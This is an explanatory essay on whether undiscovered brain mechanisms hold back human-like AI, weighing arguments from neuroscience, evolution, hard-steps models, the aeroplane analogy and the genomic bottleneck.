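# Unidentified brain mechanisms and the pace of building human-like artificial intelligence

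## The claim that unknown brain mechanisms hold back AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have borrowed ideas from the study of the brain since the 1940s, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the nerve cell as a logical switch. They have disagreed for about as long over how much they need to borrow. One view, called here the missing-mechanism claim, is that human intelligence depends on particular brain mechanisms produced by evolution, that neuroscience has yet to find some of them, and that human-like AI has been slow to arrive because researchers can't build in mechanisms that are still unknown.

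Here, a mechanism is an organised set of parts and operations in the brain that produces a capacity. One example would be a rule by which connections between nerve cells strengthen after a success. Creativity would not count as a mechanism, because the word names a capacity without specifying what produces it.

Human-like AI learns and behaves as people do, whereas human-level AI performs as well as people on nearly all tasks, by whatever means. A chess program that examines millions of positions a second beats every grandmaster but does not play like one. A machine that learned words at a toddler's pace and made a toddler's mistakes would be human-like in that respect, but it would be useless as a translator.

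AI advanced very fast in 2025 and 2026. Even *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI needs far more neuroscience than it gets, says that the leading models are improving rapidly and solving open problems in mathematics. Progress is therefore now slow only in particular abilities, such as doing housework in an unfamiliar kitchen or learning on the job.

### Neurons, networks and training

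The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron collects signals through branching fibres called dendrites. When enough signals arrive close together, it fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along a longer fibre called the axon. The axon ends at synapses, junctions where the neuron releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience. Most neuroscientists think these changes are the main physical basis of learning. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, spread more widely and affect how whole groups of neurons respond and how readily their synapses change.

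An artificial neural network keeps a thin sketch of all this. Each unit multiplies its inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ by numbers called weights, which stand in for synaptic strengths, then adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset. Large networks stack such units in many layers and have billions of weights. Before training the weights are typically random and the output is rubbish. The designer chooses a loss function, a quantity that is high when the outputs are bad, and a computer works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This procedure is gradient descent:

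$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For example, a single unit with one weight of 0.5, no offset and no extra function outputs 1 when its input is 2. If the desired output is 3 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is −8, so with $\eta = 0.05$ the weight rises to 0.9, the output rises to 1.8, and the loss drops to 1.44. Another step brings the loss to about 0.52. Training a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, consists largely of repeating such steps for billions of weights at once, with a loss that measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text.

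Credit assignment is the problem of working out which connections in a network are responsible for its errors and successes. It is difficult when a network has billions of connections in many layers. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation, an algorithm that uses calculus to carry the error backwards from the output through every layer. Nobody knows exactly how the brain solves it, so the brain's learning rule, the procedure by which experience changes the strengths of its connections, is one of the better candidates for a missing mechanism.

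### What counts as finding a mechanism

The vision scientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding any information-processing system requires explaining it at three levels: its goal, the algorithm that reaches that goal, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm.

An eye reflex is a good example because neuroscientists can say a fair amount about its goal, its algorithm and its physical parts. The goal is to keep the image on the retina still while the head moves. The algorithm turns the eyes in the opposite direction to the head, at the head's speed multiplied by some gain, and corrects the gain if the image still slips. Zador and colleagues describe a circuit that responds in about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to take part. When new glasses make the old gain wrong, the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the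 brain, detects the slip and recalibrates the reflex over hours to days.

A phone camera that stabilizes its image has the same goal as the reflex that steadies the eye, and a similar algorithm. It uses a gyroscope and a tiny motor instead of an inner ear and muscles, so it does not need the biological mechanism. A complaint that AI lacks some piece of the brain therefore means little until we know whether the missing piece is a goal, an algorithm or a physical part. A missing physical part matters only if nothing else in the machine does its job.

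The camera also shows that identifying a mechanism, copying it and reinventing it are different achievements. Neuroscientists identify a mechanism when they can say what its parts do and how they produce the capacity. Copying a mechanism might not require this understanding. If someone scanned a brain in enough detail and ran the result as a brain emulation (a computer simulation that behaves as that particular brain does), the emulation would include the mechanism even if nobody had identified it. Engineers reinvent a mechanism when they build something that does the same job without having looked at the brain's version.

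### Four steps

Spelled out, the missing-mechanism claim is a chain:

1. Human intelligence depends on some evolved mechanism, X.
2. Nobody has identified X.
3. Human-like AI needs X or an equivalent.
4. Finding or copying X is slow.

If all four hold, human-like AI has to wait for X. If any one fails, a missing mechanism is not what holds back human-like AI, though progress might still be slow for lack of data, computing power or good robot hands.

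The claim that unknown brain mechanisms hold back AI fails if human intelligence comes from a great many ordinary neurons doing ordinary things, because AI would then lack only size and experience. It also fails if intelligence depends on a special mechanism that is already in every textbook. In that case engineers could look the mechanism up, and the question is why they have not used it. The blog essay *Why Brains Beat AI* overlooks this second case by treating mechanisms described in a textbook as if they were unidentified. It presents dendrites as one of thousands of brain mechanisms absent from AI, and supports the count by pointing to an introductory textbook that describes hundreds of them.

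Marr's levels help in assessing the step from "people rely on X" to "AI needs X" because they separate a computation from the physical parts that perform it. Human thought certainly depends on dendrites as physical parts. AI might need the computation that dendrites perform, but other parts may perform it too. An argument changes the meaning of X if it uses X for the physical part in people and for the computation in machines.

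The words "or an equivalent" also make the last step harder to support. Proponents have to show both that neuroscience is slow and that engineers are unlikely to reach an equivalent without relying on brain research. The second point is the part of their case they argue least.

An argument like this is also less likely to hold than any one of its steps. If someone gave each of the four steps an 80% chance of being true, assuming the steps before it, the chance that all four are true would be $0.8^4$, or about 41%. The figures are only an illustration, but a person can find every step plausible and still have reason to doubt the conclusion.

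### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They disputed a forecast by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil that machine intelligence would far exceed human intelligence by about 2045. Allen and Greaves accepted that computers would get faster, but argued that the singularity would also require smarter software, which in turn would require a scientific understanding of human cognition that had barely begun. The web page *Existential risk from AI*, which maps such arguments, quotes their most categorical claim, that until science can explain in depth how people think, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity."

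Allen and Greaves argued that this understanding would come slowly because of a "complexity brake". The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised the knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. In the passage that the economist Arnold Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast the brain with a computer's regular arrays of identical transistors. They write that evolution and environment have refined every structure and circuit in the brain individually, so that understanding it is "getting harder as we learn more." They also argue that a wiring diagram would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, which would not let anyone simulate the bird flying without also knowing how everything works together.

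Allen and Greaves make the strongest form of the missing-mechanism claim, in which there are many unknown mechanisms rather than one. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) breaks their argument into premises and finds that it has to rule out rapid progress by three routes to the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, and building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves give reasons for thinking the first two are slow. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, their case against building from scratch rests mainly on the observation that AI research looked far from success and did not seem to be speeding up, plus the assertion that the complexity brake applies there too. AI Impacts judged the support too thin to evaluate because nobody had comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI.

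Systems that pass professional examinations and write working software arrived before scientists had any deep understanding of cognition. The categorical claim was therefore too strong if it was meant to cover human-level performance on tasks like those. Whether it holds for human-like AI is still an open question.

Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). A blog post from the same week, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), reprints long passages from both sides. Part of his reply defends extrapolation. Kurzweil thought the price and capacity of computing were predictable in aggregate, just as the laws of thermodynamics can predict the behavior of a gas even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He also argued that when one technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, the pressure to find the next one grows.

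Kurzweil argued that a separate design for every brain circuit would take hundreds of trillions of bytes to specify, far more than the genome holds. He concluded that the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections must come from a much smaller set of patterns, repeated with variations. This is a good argument against the idea that every part of the brain has its own design, but a weaker one against the claim that some part remains unidentified, because a compact design can be very hard to work out from the finished product.

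Kurzweil also denied wanting to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. His plan was to learn how types of neurons and modules work and use those findings to guide AI. So both sides expected brain science to help but disagreed about how fast it would advance. Kurzweil also remarked, almost in passing, that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight" into how the brain does similar things. That remark, which undercuts the claim that AI needs unidentified brain mechanisms, has held up better than most of the exchange. The blogger thought Allen had the stronger case on the difficulties ahead.

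### From a brake to a research programme

Neuroscientists and AI researchers who want the two fields to work together usually make a milder claim. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), for example, Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, and three colleagues argued that the space of possible designs for a general intelligence is vast, and that probably only a small fraction of them work. The human brain is the only existing proof that such a design is possible, so they thought it made sense to look there. They cared about goals and algorithms, Marr's upper two levels, and did not insist on biological detail.

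Hassabis and colleagues gave a reason to expect neuroscience to help AI, but they did not show that AI needs it. If a fraction $p$ of designs work and someone tries designs at random, the expected number of tries is $1/p$. If a hint from the brain narrows the search to a region where a larger fraction $q$ work, the expected number falls to $1/q$, which could be an enormous reduction. But engineers do not search at random, and one known success is little evidence of how many others exist.

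The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and more than two dozen co-authors, among them the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, emphasized the abilities people share with other animals rather than human intellect. In a paper posted in 2022 and published in Nature Communications in 2023, they proposed an "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, while in the embodied version an artificial animal has to deal with the physical world as well as its living counterpart does. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. Such abilities are the product of some 500 million years of evolution, and Zador and his colleagues expected the circuits behind them to hold the lessons that AI most needed.

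Much the same community met in August 2025, when the US National Science Foundation brought about seventy researchers and programme managers to a workshop on NeuroAI, the joint study of brains and AI. In a 2026 paper that came out of the workshop, Zador and colleagues identify three capability gaps that they think scaling alone is unlikely to close. Some of these gaps fit the missing-mechanism claim better than others.

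One weakness of current AI is acting in the physical world. Zador and colleagues write that no existing system can crack an egg, separate the yolk and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Acting in real time on noisy sensations, with no chance to reset after a mistake, differs from the problems that today's models train on. But part of their explanation concerns the body. A human fingertip has roughly 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, and tendons and muscles store energy and absorb shocks that a rigid robot has to manage by computation. A robot without good skin lacks a known body part rather than an unknown brain mechanism. The neural part of their explanation is predictive coding, the theory that each level of the cortex predicts its input and passes on only the errors. This could be one of the unidentified mechanisms, though they add that the direct physiological evidence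 for it is still contested.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), an earlier and longer report of the workshop, goes further and hypothesises that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Its main argument is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. But those examples are all animals with a shared evolutionary history, so they cannot show whether intelligence requires a body or whether a body is just something animals have in common.

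The best argument for a missing mechanism is the gap in learning between brains and AI. A doctor improves with each patient, whereas most deployed AI systems stop learning when training ends. Giving a model documents to consult or a longer text window helps, but Zador and colleagues argue that such measures "simulate memory without implementing learning". Further training can damage what the model already knew, whereas brains learn quickly without erasing old knowledge. The usual account is that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records single episodes fast, the cortex learns slowly across many of them, and replay during sleep passes material from one to the other. This outline is decades old, but the details of how it works are still missing. Neuromodulators help to set when and how much each synapse changes, and Zador and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are only beginning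 to understand how these signals interact.

Efficiency is the remaining gap, and its causes are mostly known. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, while the brain runs on roughly 20 watts. Over twenty years, a brain would use about 3.5 megawatt-hours, some 14,000 times less. The comparison favours the brain a little, because it leaves out the energy used by evolution and one trained model can serve millions of people. The paper attributes the wasted energy to familiar features of computer hardware, above all the separation of memory from processing, which makes chips spend more energy moving data than calculating. It is harder to explain in this way why AI needs so much data, when a child learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples.

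Zador and colleagues call the neuroscience behind their principles well characterised and say the field lacks a coordinated programme to connect those principles. They also complain that useful findings go unused for years because nobody who could build with them understands them, and part of their remedy is to train people in both neuroscience and AI. They write as if something basic were still hidden only when they discuss the longer term. They think a working digital twin of the human brain, which they place twenty years away, would supply principles of architecture that no one can currently derive.

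## What evolution's long search says about difficulty

Evolution produced the human brain without any theory of how brains work. Mutation and selection found whatever mechanisms human intelligence depends on, so the record of that search is some evidence of how hard they are to find. Engineers might find equivalents without waiting for neuroscience if evolution needed little luck, but they have less reason to expect this if it needed a rare accident.

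### Two arguments from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers probably can too. Moravec compared the situation to the time before aeroplanes, when birds, bats and insects already showed that heavy things could fly. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two arguments that such remarks run together. The one they call the argument from problem difficulty has four premises:

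1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If human-level AI is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably build it before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept the starting point and are willing to grant the last premise. The third premise depends on a belief about engineers that evidence from evolution cannot support. In his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation, because people can plan and use theory. But someone who trusts engineers to solve even the problems that would defeat evolution doesn't need an argument from evolution.

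The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on computing power rather than trust in engineers. A genetic algorithm imitates evolution by generating many candidate designs, scoring them, and making varied copies of the best. If computers could soon run as much selection as led to humans, and if human intelligence was not hard for evolution to reach, such an algorithm should produce comparable intelligence. The result might well contain the missing mechanism without anyone having had to identify it.

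### The cost of a rerun

To estimate how much computing this would take, Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the relevant part of evolution began with nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, so engineers could skip the billions of years that went into cells and their chemistry. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive today. If each had $10^5$ neurons, as a fruit fly does, they would have $10^{24}$ neurons in total. This is a high estimate, because many small insects have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied the total by ten to cover all other animals. Humans add little to it, because before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with under $10^{18}$ neurons altogether.

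To fit a billion years into one, the computer has to run $10^9$ times faster than life. Computing speed is measured in FLOPS, floating-point operations (roughly, sums) per second. If simulating one neuron in real time takes $c$ FLOPS, the rerun needs

$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times c = c \times 10^{34}\ \text{FLOPS}$$

A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOPS, and treating groups of neurons as units could reduce this to about 1. A realistic model of the neuron's electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million, and dividing each neuron into many compartments could raise that to about $10^{10}$. These inputs give a range of $10^{34}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOPS. Shulman and Bostrom report $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$, so their low end is about a thousand times smaller than the one their own figures give.

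For comparison, they used Japan's K computer, then the fastest in the world at $10^{16}$ FLOPS. They cite a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, which would bring computers to about $10^{31}$ after another century. The fastest conventional supercomputers now exceed $10^{18}$. A data centre with 500,000 AI chips, each performing $2 \times 10^{15}$ low-precision operations a second, would reach $10^{21}$, which is still $10^{13}$ times too slow for the low end of the range.

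The estimate may be far too high, though, because natural selection is an inefficient way to search for intelligence. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them. Much selection is for other traits, such as resistance to parasites that are themselves evolving, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Engineers could reward intelligence directly, make tests harder gradually, and score a candidate without simulating its whole life. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the surroundings would have to be very realistic, but a sceptic could insist that they would.

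They say that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Saving ten would bring the low end down to $10^{24}$ FLOPS, a thousand times more than the data centre above. Saving 25 would bring even the high end down to $10^{19}$, which is already within reach. The calculation therefore doesn't settle whether a rerun is feasible, but it does show how much computing power it would take to copy natural selection directly, which may be why nobody trains leading AI systems that way. Natural selection gets little information from each organism beyond how many descendants it left, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every weight to improve the system.

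### Observation selection effects

All of this assumes that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, and the fact that humans exist is poor evidence for that. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, the inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them. This is an observation selection effect, because only planets where such intelligence evolves have observers.

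Intelligent creatures could live on a planet without sonar, so bats are evidence that sonar is not absurdly hard to evolve. Humans are not the same kind of evidence about intelligence, because any creature considering the question must already be intelligent. Shulman points out that an engineer who ignored this difference might conclude that sonar and AI are about equally difficult.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. Ten people wake up in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand do if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms and want to know how the coin landed.

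Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some reference class of observers, here the people in the rooms. Your chance of being in the first ten rooms is 1 after heads and 0.01 after tails, so the probability of heads is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = \frac{100}{101}$$

The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so it starts out a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning your room number then cancels that advantage exactly, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

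The choice between self-sampling and self-indication greatly affects what our own evolution tells us about the difficulty of producing intelligence. Under self-sampling, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, every one of them finds that evolution produced intelligence, so the observation doesn't distinguish an easy process from an extremely hard one. Under self-indication, a universe in which intelligence evolves easily is vastly more likely because it contains vastly more observers like us. Other facts, such as our late arrival and the absence of visible aliens, moderate this conclusion, but self-indication still rules out extreme difficulty. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, someone who accepts self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence favours extreme difficulty by a trillion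 trillion to one.

That is a lot to conclude from our existence alone. The same principle also implies that anyone who gives any chance at all to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us must be certain that it does. People who find this unacceptable have to look at the details of evolutionary history instead.

The selection effect itself is also disputed. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises Whitmire's argument that life on Earth does count as evidence that life starts easily. Whitmire thinks we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it arose, and not treat it as certain because we know it happened. The same reasoning would apply to intelligence. But it assumes that we can treat Earth as a random draw from all suitable planets, which is the point in dispute.

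### Octopuses and crows

A selection effect guarantees that intelligence and its prerequisites evolved once, among our own ancestors, but not that clever animals exist on other branches of the tree of life. Their existence is evidence of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar abilities.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and a captive crow called Betty bent a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to the great apes in some respects.

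So evolution can get from a worm to learning, memory and tool use without a very unlikely step. This leaves Shulman with three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve once nervous systems exist. There may be a very unlikely step between crows or chimpanzees and people. Or the common ancestor may have had an unusually good kind of nervous system that could be scaled up, and every clever animal since has inherited it.

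If an ancient worm had the lucky mechanism, flies and octopuses probably have it too, and neuroscientists can experiment on them far more freely than on people. Shulman and Bostrom draw a parallel with eyes, which have evolved in many lineages but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that were present in a shared ancestor. An equally obscure shared mechanism could underlie both human and octopus intelligence.

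The missing-mechanism claim fits better with an unlikely step late in human evolution. Octopus or crow brains may work in ways that cannot be extended to human thought, much as a chess program's methods do not extend to other tasks. The fact that no other living species has reached human-level intelligence is only weak evidence for such a step, because the first species to get there may take over the niche and prevent others from following.

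### The timing of human evolution

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life. Carter saw no reason for the typical time needed to evolve intelligence to be close to the lifetime of a star, so it was probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, humans should have appeared on a much younger Earth. The typical time is therefore probably much longer than a star's lifetime, in which case most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do tend to produce it late.

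*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) tests the assumption that unrelated durations rarely match. In one of its three comparisons, only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides have half-lives between a tenth of a year and ten years. Across all three, about 97% of cases fit the assumption. This supports Carter's reasoning as long as the time intelligence takes to evolve is unrelated to how long the planet stays habitable.

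Carter explained the low odds by supposing that evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps, which Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as steps that are unlikely to happen in the time available. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with a burglar who has one hour to pick several locks in a row by trial and error. If we hear only about burglars who succeed, the locks that would normally take one hour, ten hours or a million years all seem to have taken about the same time, because a burglar can finish within the hour only if every hard lock happens to open quickly.

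Timing therefore says little about how hard each step was, but it does limit how many there were. If evolution needs $n$ hard steps in sequence, the chance of finishing them by time $t$ grows roughly as $t^n$. Among planets that succeed within their habitable period $T$, the share that have succeeded by time $t$ is

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

If Earth has roughly a billion habitable years left, humans appeared about 80% of the way through its habitable period. If evolving intelligent life takes seven hard steps, only $0.8^7$, or 21%, of the planets where it evolves would produce it this early. With fifty hard steps, the share would be about one in 70,000. Shulman estimates that there were between zero and seven.

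Hard steps should also be spread out. If there were five and the last has just happened, the other four could fall anywhere in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them falls in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is then about $4 \times 6/4500$, or half a percent. This is evidence against a long series of improbable inventions peculiar to the human brain, but not against many ordinary adaptations, each easy for selection to produce but hard for a neuroscientist to work out. The complexity brake that Allen and Greaves described requires only these ordinary adaptations.

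One improbable invention late in evolution would also fit the timing. The online essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a hypothetical brain with an easy part, which ordinary selection improves, and a crude part that works badly. By luck, a far better replacement for the crude part appears, and selection then adapts the rest of the brain to it. This scenario is close to a pure form of the missing-mechanism claim. It shows that timing cannot rule the claim out, but it gives no evidence that such a replacement happened.

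### Were there any hard steps?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; journal version 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spaced fairly evenly, about 840 million years apart on average. Both patterns fit Carter's model, but Mills and colleagues think there are other explanations.

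An event can look unique because the evidence of other cases has vanished. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis from bacteria only once, over a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same with different bacteria about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out long ago, nobody would have recognised them as a second case. An early success can also prevent later ones by occupying the niche or changing the environment. Humans may have done this to Neanderthals, though researchers still dispute our role in their extinction.

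Mills and colleagues argue that humans appeared late because oxygen built up slowly. Humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, judging from the highest places where people live permanently. The atmosphere has reliably had that much oxygen for only about the last 400 million years, so people could not have lived here for the first 91% of Earth's history, no matter how easily intelligence evolves. If that is right, the timescales are not independent, and Carter's inference to extreme difficulty loses much of its support.

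Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. The late arrival of breathable air explains why humans did not appear earlier, but not how human intelligence arose or how likely it was afterward. Oxygen alone also does not explain why humans took another 400 million years to appear.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that evolution's search was hard at only two points, the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. In both cases, they argue, a code and the machinery that interprets it have to emerge together. Cells read the genetic code with molecules that the code specifies, so neither is any use without the other. In the paper's notation, a code $C$ specifies an interpreter $I = f(C)$, the interpreter helps to reproduce the code, $C = g(I)$, and evolution has to find a stable pair that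 satisfies both equations.

If they are right about language, one of the great barriers in human evolution lies where we might expect a missing mechanism. AI developers don't face the same barrier, because a language model trains on text in languages that already exist, whereas our ancestors had to develop a language and the ability to interpret it together. A step that is nearly impossible for evolution can therefore require no work from engineers.

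### Why brains would look complex anyway

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that the brain's intricacy and efficiency, and our poor understanding of it, are almost worthless as evidence that AI is a long way off, though many people draw that lesson from evolution. Even if a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, were enough, he wrote, "my brain would still look the way it does."

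A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth even more dangerous, so selection favours clever ways of getting more ability from a smaller brain. A childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances, so selection also favours inheriting some behaviours as instincts. Millions of individuals live and reproduce anyway, so testing refinements on them takes almost no extra resources. An animal with a powerful all-purpose learning system might also learn a great deal without wanting to reproduce. Kokotajlo suspects that much of the brain's inherited complexity keeps animals pursuing the right goals and adds little to their abilities.

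The reasoning is good, but "almost worthless" evidence still counts a little. If brains had turned out to be simple, everyone would have taken that as strong evidence that a simple design suffices, so finding them complex must count at least slightly the other way. Suppose brains were certain to look complex if intelligence requires complexity, and 90% likely to look complex if it does not. Then seeing a complex brain would raise the odds that complexity is required by a factor of only $1/0.9$, or about 1.1.

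Kokotajlo says that a good argument from some property X of the brain must show both that powerful AI probably needs X and that engineers will not work out X fairly soon after their systems match the brain in size and training time. Kokotajlo takes those two variables to be the ones that matter most. The two conditions are much the same as the last two steps of the missing-mechanism claim, and a list of differences between brains and artificial networks does not establish either.

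### What flight can show

Kokotajlo's example is powered flight. In the late nineteenth century, a sceptic could have correctly pointed out that nobody knew how birds soared without flapping or how they steered, and that no machine had feathers. An optimist could have replied that the most important measure was engine power relative to weight, and that a flying machine would follow soon after engines matched bird muscles on that measure.

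A research assistant collected figures on engines, mostly from before 1910. Power-to-weight ratios rose over the decades, and powered flight arrived at about the time they matched that of bird muscle. Kokotajlo concluded that who invented the aeroplane depended on insight and experiment, but the decade of its invention depended on engines. The data are rough. Many engines are missing, some steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, and the value for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo did not think better figures would change the overall picture.

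Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable before collecting the figures, but more than a century after people had learned what worked by building aeroplanes. Someone in 1890 would have had to pick that ratio from many candidates. People forecasting AI are in the same position when they choose size and training time as the key variables, and Kokotajlo defines both terms loosely.

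Power also cannot replace every kind of understanding. Kokotajlo concedes that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times stronger. He described a craft with rotors on top and a low centre of gravity to show that even a crude design would be easy to control if its engines were strong enough. He later admitted that this arrangement would not keep the craft steady, because the thrust tilts with it.

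Other cases might support the opposite conclusion. Living cells show that microscopic machines can copy themselves, but after decades of progress in making tiny components, engineers still have not built a general-purpose machine that can do this. Kokotajlo called flight weak evidence and wanted someone to study many attempts to build things that already existed in nature.

Flight is also a better guide to human-level AI than to human-like AI. An aeroplane carries loads through the air, which is the useful part of what a bird does, but it does so by other means. It cannot flap, perch or take off from a branch, and Kokotajlo cites a source for the claim that there is still no full theory of flapping flight. Someone in 1900 who wanted a machine that flew like a bird would have had good reason to study birds, and would have waited much longer than for an aeroplane.

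Kokotajlo thought a decent argument for the other side could be built on data efficiency, meaning how much a learner gains from each example. AI that runs companies or designs chips has to learn from scarce and expensive experience. If it learned much more slowly than people, it would make costly mistakes along the way, and its skills would be out of date by the time it had them. That would meet the first condition. As for the second, researchers had spent decades trying to match human efficiency. Larger networks learned more from each example, but on the trend they would still fall short after growing by several orders of magnitude. A brute-force search for a better design might take roughly as much effort as evolution's search did.

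Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not accept it. He had not checked its claims, some of them seemed false to him, and he could imagine someone in 1895 saying similar things about the energy efficiency of birds, which aeroplanes turned out not to need. The comparison with people may also be unfair, because a child starts with whatever evolution has already built in, while a network usually starts from random weights. Part of the human advantage could therefore come from inheritance rather than a better way of learning. The size of that part depends on how much the genome can store.

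## How much brain machinery the genome can carry

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair can take one of four forms, which requires two bits to record, so the whole genome holds about $6 \times 10^9$ bits, or 750 megabytes. All the instructions DNA carries for building a brain must fit in that space, along with those for building the rest of the body and maintaining every cell. The size of the genome therefore limits how much inherited brain machinery neuroscientists could find.

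### Counting bits

The limit hardly matters for a very small animal. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, start with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a genome of $10^8$ base pairs that can hold about $2 \times 10^8$ bits. A table recording whether each possible connection between the neurons exists needs $302^2$ bits, or about $9 \times 10^4$, and a few times more if it also records connection strengths. The genome could hold the basic table about two thousand times over.

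The human cortex has about $10^{10}$ neurons and roughly $10^{14}$ connections. Identifying one neuron among $10^{10}$ takes about 33 bits, so listing the target of every connection would take around $3 \times 10^{15}$ bits. Shuvaev and colleagues put the requirement at $10^{15}$ bits or more and round the genome's capacity to $10^9$ bits, making the genome too small by a factor of 100,000 to a million. Zador, a co-author, calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

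The calculation shows that the genome cannot list the brain's connections one by one, but it could still hold rules for making them, because a short rule can specify a very large network. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, describes a grid of any size. Learning or chance must determine whatever the rules leave open.

Kurzweil bases his case for a compact design on the same arithmetic. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he removed repeated sequences from the genome and arrived at 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word takes up. A later passage, which The NESS (2010) quotes on its blog, gives about 50 million bytes, still small by the standards of modern software.

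Fifty million bytes is 400 million bits, which still leaves $2^{400{,}000{,}000}$ possible designs to search, nearly all of them useless. No one can read the brain's design off the genome either, because the information takes a complicated route through cells and embryos before it becomes a brain. The NESS reports that Kurzweil and his critic, the biologist PZ Myers, agreed on this.

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) drew a different lesson from the bottleneck, arguing that most animal behaviour comes from wiring present at birth and owes little to clever learning algorithms. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Some species of deer mice dig long, elaborate burrows while their close relatives dig simple ones, and pups raised by foster parents of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Natural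 selection favours animals that are capable from birth. If one species is born performing at 98% of its adult level and another starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, the first will outcompete the second, provided the adults are equally capable.

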